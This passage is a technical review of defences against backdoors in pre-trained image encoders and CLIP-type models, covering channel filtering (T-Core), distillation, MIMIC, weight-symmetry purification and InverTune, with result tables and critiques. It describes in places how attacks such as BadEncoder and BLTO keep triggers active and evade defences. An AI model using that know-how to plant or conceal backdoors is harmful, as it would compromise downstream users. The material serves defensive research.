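T-Core's seeds are the most typical pictures of their class. A newer method, from *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026), selects almost the opposite, keeping the samples that the network remains uncertain about. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. Networks usually learn the trigger quickly and become confident about poisoned samples, while difficult clean samples stay uncertain. This gap shrinks near the end of training, when the network is confident about most samples, so the method averages the entropy over many passes through the data. It also widens the gap by pushing the uncertain samples towards softer labels during training.

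This requires no clean data, but it requires training the whole network. When Zhang and colleagues trained only a head on a clean encoder, they found no consistent difference in learning speed between clean and poisoned samples. The head learned BadNets samples about as fast as clean ones and Blended samples more slowly, so selecting uncertain samples could favour poisoned ones. Even in ordinary training, according to *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), some clean samples end up with losses similar to those of poisoned ones, so a fixed loss threshold can't separate them exactly.

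An outside model can also help find clean data. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, a public model trained on captioned images, to pick out a clean subset that Fine-Pruning and Adversarial Neuron Pruning can use. This avoids relying on the suspect encoder, but the user has to trust a second downloaded model.

Typical samples are probably the safer choice for someone who can train only a head, but they may be less useful for recovery. A channel that matters only for unusual trucks does little to lower the loss on typical ones. If the subset contains few unusual pictures, such a channel could get a low mask value even though it has nothing to do with a backdoor.

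## Filtering the channels of a pre-trained encoder

T-Core collects trusted pictures mainly so that the defender can use them to judge the encoder. In the next stage, Encoder Channel Filtering, the defender uses unlearning and recovery to sort the encoder's channels into trusted and untrusted. The defender reuses the classification head that T-Core trained on the whole untrusted dataset and keeps it fixed while changing the encoder.

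### The procedure

Unlearning uses the whole downstream dataset $D$, including any poisoned pictures in it. It raises the loss by changing only the scales and shifts in the encoder's normalisation layers, written $\theta_{\text{norm}}$:

$$\max_{\theta_{\text{norm}}}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L\big(f(g(x;\theta)),\,y\big)$$

Here $g$ is the encoder with parameters $\theta$, and $f$ is the head. The defender stops once accuracy on the training data falls below 20%. The filters keep their weights, so each layer can still detect the same patterns, but the network amplifies, weakens or reverses its responses to them in ways that make it less accurate.

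For recovery, the defender freezes the damaged parameters $\hat\theta$ and learns a mask on the trusted subset $D_{\text{sub}}$:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{sub}}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{sub}}} L\big(f(g(x;\,m\odot\hat\theta)),\,y\big)$$

As in Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, the mask has one value per channel, which starts at 1 and stays between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues use Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a step size of 0.01 for 120 passes through the subset.

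The defender then returns to the original encoder and ranks the channels within each layer by mask value. The lowest 10% of each layer become the untrusted channels $\psi$, and the rest are the trusted channels $\chi$. In a ResNet-18, about 480 of the 4,800 channels are untrusted. The defender gives these new random weights and trains them together with a new head, whose parameters are $\phi$:

$$\min_{\phi,\,\psi}\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{clean}}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}} L\big(f(g(x;\,\psi\cup\chi);\,\phi),\,y\big)$$

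$D_{\text{clean}}$ is a pool of images that starts as the trusted subset and grows during training. The trusted channels stay as they were in the downloaded encoder.

ULRL, the method from Min and colleagues, also resets suspect neurons, but only in the final layer, whereas T-Core resets channels inside the encoder.

### Changes from Reconstructive Neuron Pruning

The equations for unlearning and recovery closely resemble those of Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, which Zhang and colleagues neither cite nor test. The settings differ in almost every respect:

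| | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | T-Core's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters that unlearning changes | All weights | Normalisation scales and shifts |
| Pictures for unlearning | About 500, known to be clean | The whole downstream dataset, unvetted |
| Accuracy at which unlearning stops | 10% (20% in the released code) | 20% |
| Pictures for recovery | The same 500 | The trusted subset |
| What the mask multiplies | The normalisation scale | The channel's filter weights |
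| Length of recovery | 20 passes, step size 0.2 | 120 passes, step size 0.01, with Adam |
| Channels selected | As many as a 2% accuracy loss allows | The lowest 10% in each layer |
| Treatment of selected channels | Pruning, with no retraining | New random weights, then retraining with the head |

Changing only the normalisation parameters saves memory, but it gives up the asymmetry between unlearning and recovery that Li and colleagues considered essential. T-Core's unlearning adjusts two numbers per channel and its recovery adjusts one. This is close to the version Li and colleagues tried with channel masks in both steps, which hardly changed the network's response to the trigger.

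Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe their process as imbalanced, and in one respect it is. A normalisation scale can take any value, including a negative one, while the mask must stay between 0 and 1. If unlearning reduces a useful channel's scale from 1 to 0.1, recovery can't simply reverse the change, because that would require a mask value of 10.

Unlearning can use unvetted pictures with fairly little risk. If an attacker has poisoned a fifth of one CIFAR-10 class, only about 2% of the dataset is poisoned, so clean pictures dominate the average loss. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (2024) uses random noise instead of pictures for unlearning. In the first few steps, this lowered both clean accuracy and the attack success rate, whereas clean unlearning lowered only clean accuracy. After more steps, the two procedures had similar results, and the weight changes from random noise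 also exposed backdoor channels. The experiment ranked channels by weight change and used no mask, but it suggests that the choice of pictures matters less for unlearning than for recovery.

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) notes that most pruning methods don't apply the mask directly to the model's weights. T-Core does, so batch normalisation can cancel the mask's effect. If the normalisation layer computes its standard deviation from the current batch, halving a channel's weights also halves the standard deviation, and the layer's output stays the same. The mask can affect the output only if the layer uses averages stored from earlier training.

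The 20% stopping point also leaves the GTSRB network with more of its ability than the CIFAR-10 network when recovery begins. An accuracy of 20% is twice that of random guessing on CIFAR-10's ten classes, but almost nine times that of random guessing on GTSRB's 43 traffic-sign classes.

### An illustration with three channels

The following example is invented, but it shows how the filter can find a backdoor channel and how it can miss one. A network has three channels with scales $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$, all equal to 1. For a certain clean picture, the score of the correct class minus the score of the attacker's class is

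$$M = 2g_1 + 1.2g_2 - 0.1g_3 - 1$$

This margin is $2.1$, and the network is right whenever the margin is positive. Channels 1 and 2 help with the ordinary task. Channel 3 carries the backdoor and slightly lowers the margin even on a clean picture. The trigger changes channel 3's term to $-5g_3$, which lowers the margin to $-2.8$, so the network chooses the attacker's class.

Unlearning moves the scales in the direction that lowers the clean margin. The margin's gradient is $(2,\ 1.2,\ -0.1)$, so a step of 0.45 times the gradient changes the scales to

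$$g_1 = 1-0.9 = 0.1,\qquad g_2 = 1-0.54 = 0.46,\qquad g_3 = 1+0.045 = 1.045$$

The margin is now about $-0.35$, so the network misclassifies the clean picture. Unlearning has almost switched off the most useful channel and slightly strengthened the backdoor.

Recovery multiplies each scale by a mask value $m_k$ and lowers the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-M})$. If channel $k$ has coefficient $a_k$ in the margin, the derivative of the loss is

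$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_k} = -\frac{a_k\,g_k}{1+e^{M}}$$

A positive value pulls the mask down. A negative value would push it up, but the mask is already at its maximum of 1. The table also shows what happens after a larger unlearning step of 0.6:

| | Before unlearning | Step of 0.45 | Step of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of channel 1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Scale of channel 2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
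| Scale of channel 3 | 1 | 1.045 | 1.06 |
| Clean margin | 2.1 | −0.35 | −1.17 |
| Pull on mask 1 | −0.218 | −0.117 | 0.305 |
| Pull on mask 2 | −0.131 | −0.324 | −0.256 |
| Pull on mask 3 | 0.011 | 0.061 | 0.081 |

After the step of 0.45, only mask 3 has a downward pull. This pull is more than five times as strong as before unlearning, almost entirely because the network now gets the picture wrong, since the channel has hardly changed. Ten updates of ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 1 would lower mask 3 to about 0.4 in the damaged network, but only to about 0.9 in the original. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that recovery without unlearning left the backdoor in place.

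The defender can now switch off channel 3 in the original network. The clean margin rises to 2.2, and the trigger no longer changes it. In the damaged network, switching off channel 3 would raise the margin only to about $-0.25$, and the picture would still be misclassified. So the mask can identify the right channel without restoring the damaged network's accuracy.

The step of 0.6 is too large. It makes the scale of channel 1 negative, so a useful channel now does harm, and the pull on its mask is almost four times as strong as the pull on mask 3. A defender who removes the channel with the lowest mask value would therefore remove channel 1. In the original network, this would damage the ordinary task by reducing the clean margin to 0.1, and it would leave the backdoor in place, with a triggered margin of $-4.8$.

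If channel 3 had no effect on clean pictures, its coefficient would be 0, and neither unlearning nor recovery would change it. Its mask value would stay at 1, and the filter would mark it as trusted regardless of what it did when the trigger appeared. The filter therefore depends on the backdoor doing some harm to the encoder's performance on clean pictures. Encoder attacks are designed to avoid such harm, and BadEncoder left clean accuracy almost unchanged in its original tests. In a real network, the filter might still detect such a channel, because unlearning also changes earlier layers, which may make the channel respond to clean pictures.

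The illustration uses ordinary gradient descent. Adam instead divides each mask value's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size, so a steady gradient of 0.011 moves a value about as fast as a steady gradient of 0.061. With Adam and a single picture, T-Core's recovery would find channel 3 even without unlearning. With many pictures, the gradients vary from batch to batch, and Adam moves a value quickly only if most of its gradients have the same sign. Unlearning might help by making the gradients more consistent, but Zhang and colleagues don't test the filter without it.

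### Results on poisoned encoders

To test the filter separately, Zhang and colleagues used poisoned encoders with clean downstream data, and gave the filter 20% of that data as its trusted subset. They then tried two ways of using the result. In one, they pruned the untrusted channels and trained only a new head. In the other, they reset the untrusted channels and trained them along with the head. Each cell shows clean accuracy and then attack success rate, in per cent:

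| Attack | Pre-training data | Task | No defence | Channels pruned | Channels retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 76.58 / 98.51 | 64.46 / 0.01 | 76.26 / 0.90 |
| BadEncoder | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 80.77 / 99.63 | 63.70 / 1.12 | 90.07 / 0.43 |
| BadEncoder | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 70.57 / 98.93 | 61.09 / 1.36 | 66.59 / 2.92 |
| DRUPE | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 71.85 / 97.72 | 68.38 / 1.89 | 72.06 / 2.04 |
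| DRUPE | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 71.14 / 80.49 | 61.15 / 3.64 | 73.42 / 0.91 |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 75.31 / 44.90 | 50.83 / 2.54 | 62.42 / 0.74 |
| CorruptEncoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-10 | 82.35 / 58.46 | 63.59 / 2.61 | 84.53 / 0.36 |
| SSLBackdoor | ImageNet | ImageNet-10 | 82.85 / 36.48 | 65.88 / 2.94 | 85.76 / 2.73 |

Pruning reduced the attack success rate to 5.23% or less in all 17 combinations of attack and dataset. This is the filter's strongest result because it didn't depend on retraining the encoder. Training a new head is also unlikely to explain the drop, since BadEncoder is designed to keep working after a new head is trained.

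But pruning reduced clean accuracy by about 10 points on average, and part of the fall in attack success may come from that damage. After pruning, BadEncoder's success rate on STL-10 was 0.01%, or about one of the 7,200 pictures that don't show a truck. A network with 64% accuracy and evenly spread errors would misclassify about 4% of those pictures as trucks. The pruned network may rarely predict "truck", even for real trucks. That alone would lower clean accuracy by up to 10 points, and the observed loss was 12. The accuracy for each class would show whether this happened.

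Retraining the untrusted channels restored most of the lost accuracy, and on the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB it raised accuracy 9 to 21 points above the undefended level for all five encoders tested. This gain comes from adapting a tenth of the encoder's channels to traffic signs, not from removing a backdoor. The undefended classifier keeps the whole encoder frozen. A user with no interest in backdoors could probably get a similar gain by training those channels.

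In the retraining column, Zhang and colleagues report the same two rates, 92.20% and 2.82%, for BadEncoder and DRUPE on SVHN with encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10. Two different poisoned encoders are very unlikely to match to two decimal places on both rates, so at least one pair is probably a copying error, and both results need to be set aside. In the other 15 combinations, the highest attack success rate after retraining was 3.99%.

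The CTRL encoder on CIFAR-10 fared worst. Its clean accuracy fell by 24 points after pruning and was still 13 points down after retraining. The entanglement of triggered pictures with the target class, which the CTRL paper describes, can explain at most 10 points of the loss, because the target class makes up only a tenth of the test set. The filter must also have removed channels that other classes needed.

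Zhang and colleagues compare these results with those of distillation, which trains a new encoder to imitate the old one. The filter with retraining generally performed better.

### From the filter to a finished classifier

In the full defence, the user doesn't know whether the encoder, the dataset or both are poisoned. T-Core therefore trains the new head and the reset channels on the trusted subset, then gradually adds more pictures. In each of the first ten rounds, it adds the 2% of each class's remaining pictures that have the lowest loss. In each of the next ten, it adds the 2% with the lowest loss regardless of class, which reduces the risk of adding poisoned pictures from the target class.

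Low loss eventually becomes an unreliable sign that a picture is clean, because the remaining pictures are either poisoned or difficult. T-Core then trains a temporary copy of the model for one pass on these pictures and adds the 5% whose loss fell least to the clean set. This assumes that a network learns poisoned pictures faster than difficult clean ones. The choice is surprising, because Zhang and colleagues found that learning speed was an unreliable sign of poison when they trained only a head. They argue that if the network learns some poisoned pictures slowly and they get into the clean set, an attacker would need many more of them to plant a working backdoor.

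The process stops when the pool contains 90% of the dataset. In tests with poisoned CIFAR-10 data, this was close to the limit for the Blended attack:

| Share of data used | Poisoned pictures admitted | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2.31% | 80.63% |
| 85% | 5 | 3.71% | 82.26% |
| 90% | 13 | 5.90% | 87.35% |
| 95% | 88 | 79.38% | 86.62% |

Stopping at 95% was still safe against the SIG attack, which succeeded 3.11% of the time. A defender can't tell which attack is present, so choosing a safe stopping point depends partly on luck. The speed of growth also matters. When T-Core added 5% per class in the first ten rounds and 10% overall in the next ten, the Blended attack succeeded 44.15% of the time.

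With the default settings, the full defence kept the attack success rate below 7% for every poisoned encoder, whether the dataset was clean or contained the same trigger. It also worked against most combinations of two independent attackers, although one BadNets attack on STL-10 still succeeded 10.92% of the time.

Clean accuracy is harder to explain. For the BadEncoder encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and used for STL-10, the filter with clean data and retraining had given 76.26%, but the full defence gave 55.23%, with an attack success rate of 4.29%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to STL-10's small size, since T-Core stops at 4,500 of the 5,000 training images. But the same encoder reached 66.24% when the dataset was also poisoned. DRUPE showed a similar gap on STL-10, and SSLBackdoor and CorruptEncoder were each about 9 points more accurate with a poisoned dataset than with a clean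 one. There is no obvious reason why poison should help, so differences in settings or variation between runs may account for some of the loss.

### Vision transformers and cost

The filter was designed for convolutional networks, but many newer encoders are vision transformers. A transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them largely with linear layers, which have no feature maps to prune. Zhang and colleagues treat each row of a linear layer's weight matrix as a channel. In their code, a layer of size 1536 × 512 has 1,536 channels, each computing one number from 512 inputs. The mask multiplies the row but not the bias added afterwards, so a channel with a mask value of 0 still outputs its bias.

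Unlearning changes the scales and shifts of layer normalisation, which transformers use instead of batch normalisation. Layer normalisation averages over all the features of one patch, so it doesn't cancel the effect of halving a single channel's weights.

On transformer encoders, the full defence reduced BadEncoder's success rate from 98.79% to 0.26% and DRUPE's from 99.83% to 4.50%. Clean accuracy fell from 60.33% to 56.46% for BadEncoder and from 66.22% to 64.95% for DRUPE. These tests cover the complete procedure, including data selection and retraining, so they don't show how well the filter alone works on transformers.

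For a ResNet-18 and the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, the filter took 105.6 seconds and 3,484 MB of graphics memory. All of T-Core took 1,102.3 seconds, more than half of it in the final training stage, and its memory use peaked at 5,312 MB. Like the scales and shifts, the mask values make up less than 1% of the encoder's parameters, so the optimiser needs little memory. Computation falls by less, because the gradient must still pass back through the whole encoder to reach the early layers.

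Zhang and colleagues set aside defences that check each input while the classifier is in use, partly because some of them need up to a hundred times as much computation per prediction. Others have continued with this approach, using methods that do not need to identify clean channels. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) looks for triggered pictures using only the test input and the suspect encoder, and *The Platonic Defense* (2026) checks whether the encoder's features are compatible with those of an independently trained model.

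### Whether a trusted channel is clean

Zhang and colleagues call the channels that pass the filter clean, but the mask depends on one task and one set of pictures. A mask learned from traffic signs is little evidence of what a channel does with animals. If the encoder contained a second backdoor aimed at an animal classifier, that backdoor's channels might have no effect on traffic signs and so pass the filter. A user who filters an encoder for one task therefore can't safely give it to someone else as a clean encoder.

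Zhang and colleagues also read a high mask value as a sign that a channel contributes to the ordinary task. This is surely true of some channels, but every value starts at 1, and a channel that does nothing on clean pictures stays there. A channel can therefore be "trusted" because it is useful or only because recovery did not lower its value.

The 10% cut also calls for caution because the defender fixes it before seeing any mask values, so the filter marks about 480 channels of a ResNet-18 as untrusted even if the encoder has no backdoor. By comparison, Li and colleagues pruned between 28 and 155 channels to counter twelve attacks on classifiers. When they tried pruning a fixed share of the channels in the BadNets network, 1% was enough to reduce the attack success rate to 0.47%. A larger cut is more likely to include the backdoor channels, but it also includes many useful ones.

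Applying the cut to each layer separately has some merit because it avoids comparing mask values between layers, where the same value may mean different things, and removes more channels from larger layers. When Li and colleagues pruned 56 channels from the first block of a ResNet-18, clean accuracy fell to 73.37%, but it stayed at 93.61% when they pruned 55 from the last block. The first block's layers have 64 channels each and the last block's have 512, so a similar number of channels is a much larger share of the first block. T-Core would remove about 6 channels from a 64-channel layer and 51 from a 512-channel layer.

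A quota for each layer still assumes that every layer has the same share of channels worth replacing. If a backdoor used a fifth of one layer and none of the others, the filter would leave at least half of those channels in place and replace a tenth of every other layer unnecessarily. The length of recovery may add to the problem by driving many mask values to exactly 0 or 1. With 5,000 trusted pictures in batches of 128, recovery makes about 4,800 updates, and a consistently harmful channel can go from 1 to 0 in about a hundred. The filter has to keep some channels with a value of 0 if more than a tenth of a layer ends there, and replace some with a value of 1 if less than a tenth ends below 1.

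The most important test missing from the paper is a control that resets a randomly chosen tenth of each layer. Without it, we can't tell whether the retrained encoders succeed because of the choice of channels. Zhang and colleagues also didn't vary the 10% cut, though they did vary how fast the final stage adds pictures and when it stops.

Random resetting could work better than expected. Liu and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that adding enough noise to a network before fine-tuning must remove its backdoor, since in the limit this is the same as training from scratch. If a backdoor needed every one of 20 particular channels, resetting a random tenth of the channels would break it with a probability of $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%. But if the backdoor had several independent paths, random resetting would often leave one intact.

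*PBP* (2024), which studies malware classifiers, also provides evidence that random changes to a model don't reliably remove a backdoor. When random noise was added to a backdoored model's weights, fine-tuning on clean data often brought the backdoor back. Adding noise throughout a model damages it differently from completely resetting a tenth of its channels, so this result doesn't settle how T-Core's control would turn out.

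The closest thing to a control is Lipschitz pruning, which failed on BadEncoder and DRUPE encoders at every cut-off that Zhang and colleagues tried. This suggests that the mask is a better guide to which channels to prune than the size of their weights. But the comparison is uneven, because the filtered encoders got a new head after pruning and still lost about 10 points of accuracy on average. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) gives some wider support for using data. It found that detectors that don't use clean samples fail on most of the pre-trained models in a benchmark of more than 30,000.

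Researchers who have the trigger could check the filter by counting how many of the channels with the largest trigger-activated change fall in the untrusted tenth. Iwahana and colleagues report that unlearning methods that use only clean data find a limited share of those channels in classifiers.

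## Cleaning an encoder without choosing channels

The methods so far pick out suspect channels or weights and prune or retrain them. A user who only wants a safe classifier may not need to know which channels carry the backdoor. Two other approaches change the whole encoder instead. Distillation trains a new encoder to imitate the old one, and weight-symmetry purification changes the old encoder's weights so that, ideally, only its ordinary behaviour remains.

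### Training a replacement

In distillation, a new network (the student) learns to imitate an existing one (the teacher). Here the teacher is the suspect encoder, usually after some fine-tuning, and the defender shows both networks only clean images. The trigger never appears in these images, so the student should have little chance to learn the backdoor.

Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, tried this on ResNet-18 encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the pre-training pictures (2,500) and no labels. They compared three students: a copy of the backdoored encoder, a fresh encoder with random weights, and a "warmed-up" encoder that starts fresh and first gets contrastive training on the clean pictures. These are the averages for BadEncoder over three tasks, with a fine-tuned teacher:

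| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.9% | 99.2% |
| Fine-tuned teacher alone | 68.0% | 21.6% |
| Student: backdoored copy | 69.5% | 27.5% |
| Student: fresh | 70.2% | 17.5% |
| Student: warmed-up | 68.8% | 15.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from fine-tuning the teacher, and distilling it into a new student adds a few points. The gap between the fresh and warmed-up students is unreliable, because three pairs of results in the paper's tables are identical to two decimal places for different students, which suggests copying errors.

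The fresh student may contain hardly any backdoor. Its attack success rates were 11.88% on STL-10 and 34.95% on SVHN. Han and colleagues include pictures of the target class in this rate, and counted that way, Jia and colleagues' clean encoder scored about 10% and 38%. The copy of the backdoored encoder clearly kept some of the backdoor, with rates of 24.37% and 51.71%.

Distillation did worse against large triggers and against BLTO, an attack that optimises the trigger together with the feature space. A 15×15 trigger, which covers over a fifth of a CIFAR-10 image, still succeeded 36.27% of the time on STL-10. BLTO's success rate fell only from 52.45% to 40.95%, while DRUPE's fell from 76.68% to 11.37%. Han and colleagues suggest that BLTO entangles the trigger with the target class's ordinary features. If so, a student that learns to recognise the class also learns to respond to the trigger.

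### How a backdoor passes through clean pictures

A related method called MIMIC, from Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, always starts with a fresh student and uses the suspect encoder itself as the teacher. The student learns from 2,000 clean pictures with three losses. The first pulls its final features towards the teacher's, and the second is the usual contrastive loss. The third compares attention maps, which show where in the picture a layer responds. For layer $l$, the map is

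$$A^{(l)}=\sum_k \left|F^{(l)}_k\right|^p$$

where $F^{(l)}_k$ is the feature map of channel $k$ and $p$ is a fixed power. If two channels output 3 and −4 at some position and $p$ is 2, the map's value there is 9 + 16 = 25. The student has to respond in the same places as the teacher, but any of its channels can do so.

Without the attention loss, the student inherited much of the backdoor, with an attack success rate of 69.04%. This is surprising because the student started with random weights and learned from clean pictures. If the teacher's backdoor were completely inactive on such pictures, the student would have nothing to copy. Perhaps ordinary pictures partly activate it, since the trigger was a white square and many photographs contain bright patches.

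MIMIC also gives more weight to some layers than others. It estimates the mutual information between each layer's output and the final features, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Han and colleagues describe this as locating the encoder's benign knowledge, and they prove that the information never decreases from one layer to the next. But their proof applies to any network in which each layer depends only on the one before it, with or without a backdoor, so it doesn't show where the backdoor is.

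Over six combinations of pre-training data and task, MIMIC lowered BadEncoder's average attack success rate from 97.67% to 8.14%. Average clean accuracy rose from 76.30% to 76.77%, but only because the two SVHN results rose by about 7 points each, while the other four fell by 2 to 4 points. MIMIC still lowered the attack success rate when a quarter of the supposedly clean pictures were poisoned, which is useful for a defender who can't be sure that any data is clean.

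The test on clean encoders is less reliable. Its three reported accuracies for MIMIC, 72.22%, 81.33% and 75.32%, are identical to those for the BadEncoder encoders. They were probably copied, so it remains unclear how much accuracy a clean encoder loses when MIMIC is applied to it.

### Distillation and channel filtering on the same encoders

The only direct comparison with channel filtering comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested an earlier version of the distillation method but not MIMIC. They gave the filter 20% of the clean task data. Distillation got either the same pictures or an equal number from the pre-training data. For BadEncoder and DRUPE, the averages over twelve combinations of encoder and task are:

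| Method | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Highest attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.4% | 95.2% | 99.6% |
| Distillation, pre-training pictures | 57.8% | 11.7% | 57.7% |
| Distillation, task pictures | 58.2% | 10.7% | 50.1% |
| Filter, channels pruned | 62.4% | 2.6% | 5.2% |

Both of distillation's worst results are for a DRUPE encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and used for SVHN. Their attack success rates exceed the clean encoder's 38%, so distillation probably left part of the backdoor in place. Without the four SVHN combinations, distillation's average attack success rate would be 4.9% with pre-training pictures and 4.0% with task pictures, compared with 1.8% for the filter.

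Zhang and colleagues blame the neighbouring digits in SVHN's photographs. They argue that distillation copies the teacher's features indiscriminately, including those that respond to these digits, while the filter keeps channels that help tell the classes apart. This is plausible, but the filter also uses labels, which distillation doesn't, and this gives it an advantage unrelated to locating the backdoor.

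### Moving the weights

*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that the order of a layer's channels is arbitrary. If a defender shuffles the channels and rearranges the next layer's weights to match, the network computes the same function.

A network halfway between the original and the shuffled copy can nevertheless be useless. Take a network with two hidden neurons that computes

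$$f(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

The two neurons have incoming weights of 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 2 and 3. Swapping them gives incoming weights of −1 and 1 and outgoing weights of 3 and 2, with the same output for every $x$. But if we average the two sets of weights, both incoming weights become 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every $x$ and loses everything the two networks could do, including any backdoor.

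The method, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity, uses this loss and then repairs only the ordinary behaviour:

1. The defender copies the encoder and shuffles the channels of each layer so that the copy's outputs on clean pictures, compared position by position, differ as much as possible from the original's.
2. The defender connects the two sets of weights, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, with a curve:

$$\gamma(t)=(1-t)^2\,\theta_A+2t(1-t)\,\theta_M+t^2\,\theta_B$$

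Training keeps the endpoints fixed and adjusts only the middle weights $\theta_M$, so that networks all along the curve do well on clean pictures.
3. The defender takes one network from the curve. For encoders, Peng and colleagues use $t=0.25$, which mixes 56% of $\theta_A$, 38% of $\theta_M$ and 6% of $\theta_B$.
4. This network has also lost some of its ordinary ability. The defender puts its channels back in the order that best matches the original encoder, trains a second curve between the two, and again takes the network at $t=0.25$.
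5. The defender fine-tunes the result slightly and repeats the whole procedure once.

This is a form of unlearning and recovery. The shuffle damages the encoder, as gradient ascent does in other methods, and training the curve on clean pictures does not push it to restore the response to the trigger. The curve is trained with the same loss as the original encoder, so a contrastive encoder needs no labels.

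An older method, mode connectivity repair, trains a similar curve between the backdoored network and a slightly fine-tuned copy, but without shuffling. Because these endpoints are so close to each other, the networks between them often already work well, and the backdoor often still works in them.

Peng and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, but it is weaker than they suggest in their abstract. They prove that the shuffle raises an upper bound on the average loss along the curve. The loss can still be well below that bound, and the bound rises for clean pictures as well as triggered ones. The evidence that the method removes backdoors is therefore mainly experimental.

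### Results on encoders and image-text models

With 5% of the clean training data, the method gave these results against BadEncoder on encoders trained with SimCLR, a standard contrastive algorithm. Each cell shows clean accuracy and then attack success rate, in per cent, as reported by Peng and colleagues:

| Pre-training data | Task | No defence | Mode connectivity repair | Weight symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
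| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 76.74 / 99.65 | 74.93 / 7.92 | 71.11 / 4.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 81.12 / 98.79 | 75.51 / 0.54 | 77.57 / 1.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 63.12 / 98.71 | 57.35 / 65.58 | 64.13 / 10.26 |
| ImageNet | STL-10 | 94.93 / 98.99 | 90.20 / 2.08 | 86.99 / 3.11 |
| ImageNet | GTSRB | 75.94 / 99.76 | 72.38 / 0.13 | 69.47 / 6.47 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 72.64 / 99.21 | 71.27 / 34.15 | 66.44 / 3.64 |

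Clean accuracy falls by 4.8 points on average and by almost 8 in the worst case. The older method removed the backdoor just as well except on SVHN, so the shuffle seems to matter mostly in the harder cases.

The choice of repair method mattered much more for CLIP, which learns to give a picture and its caption similar features. CLIP's training data isn't public, so Peng and colleagues used MS-COCO, a collection of about 120,000 captioned pictures. Weight symmetry cut BadEncoder's success rate from at least 97.9% to at most 1.45% in six tests, half with a trained classification layer and half with CLIP's own matching of pictures to class names. Mode connectivity repair left the rate above 96% every time. Weight symmetry lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points on average, though by 6 points in one test.

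An attacker who expects this defence could train a curve of backdoored networks and release the network at one end. Peng and colleagues tested such attacks and report that the defence still worked.

### A method for image-text models that does look for neurons

*InverTune*, which Sun, Li and colleagues presented in February 2026, also purifies CLIP-type models, but it first reconstructs the attack. The defender searches for a single small perturbation that causes errors on many pictures. In a backdoored model, such a perturbation tends to push pictures towards the attacker's target, much as Wu and Wang's weight perturbations did in classifiers. The defender therefore identifies the target as the text whose similarity to the pictures rises most.

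The defender then optimises a mask and a pattern that together act as a substitute trigger. This trigger must move pictures towards the target text, stay small, and change the pictures' appearance and original features as little as possible. Comparing activations with and without the trigger shows which layers and neurons react most. The defender groups those neurons by how similarly they respond and fine-tunes only the selected groups. One part of the loss makes their activations the same with and without the trigger, and another preserves the model's overall matching of pictures and text.

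InverTune lowered the attack success rate of BadCLIP from 98.36% to 0.49%. BadCLIP aligns triggered pictures with the target in both image and text features. Clean accuracy fell by 3.07% on average, and Sun and colleagues report using a tenth of the clean data that earlier methods needed. Peng and colleagues used a different attack on CLIP, so the two sets of results can't be ranked against each other.

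### Data and computing needs

The three approaches tested on ordinary image encoders have quite different requirements:

| Method | Clean data in the tests | What the defender trains |
|---|---|---|
| Channel filtering | 20% of the task data, labelled | Normalisation parameters and a mask, then a new head and optionally a tenth of the channels |
| Distillation | 4% to 5% of the pre-training data, unlabelled | A whole student encoder, and often the teacher |
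| Weight symmetry | 5% of the pre-training data, unlabelled (120,000 captioned pictures for CLIP) | The whole encoder, along four curves |

Users differ in which data requirement they can meet more easily. Someone building a traffic-sign classifier has labelled images of signs but may not have access to the provider's pre-training images. The CLIP result suggests that a public dataset can substitute for them, at least if it is large.

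Filtering needs the least computation. Its recovery step processes about 600,000 pictures when the trusted subset has 5,000, and it updates only the mask. Weight symmetry trains each curve for 200 passes, so four curves process about 2 million pictures with a set of 2,500, and 96 million with MS-COCO. Distillation has to run two encoders at once and store gradients for the whole student.

### Removal without a map

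Weight symmetry shuffles every layer and trains all the weights, without scoring any channel as suspicious. It still left attack success rates of about 10% or less on every encoder in these tests. A method can therefore remove a backdoor without locating it, so a low attack success rate doesn't show that the method located the backdoor. This is true even of methods such as T-Core, which choose channels but then retrain them.

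Choosing channels doesn't guarantee removal either. Peng and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on 100 ImageNet classes with 0.5% of the data poisoned by BadNets. Adversarial Neuron Pruning left an attack success rate of 94.18% and a clean accuracy of 78.44%, compared with 0.22% and 80.20% for weight symmetry. As with other pruning failures, the high attack success rate after pruning doesn't show that the backdoor was spread out.

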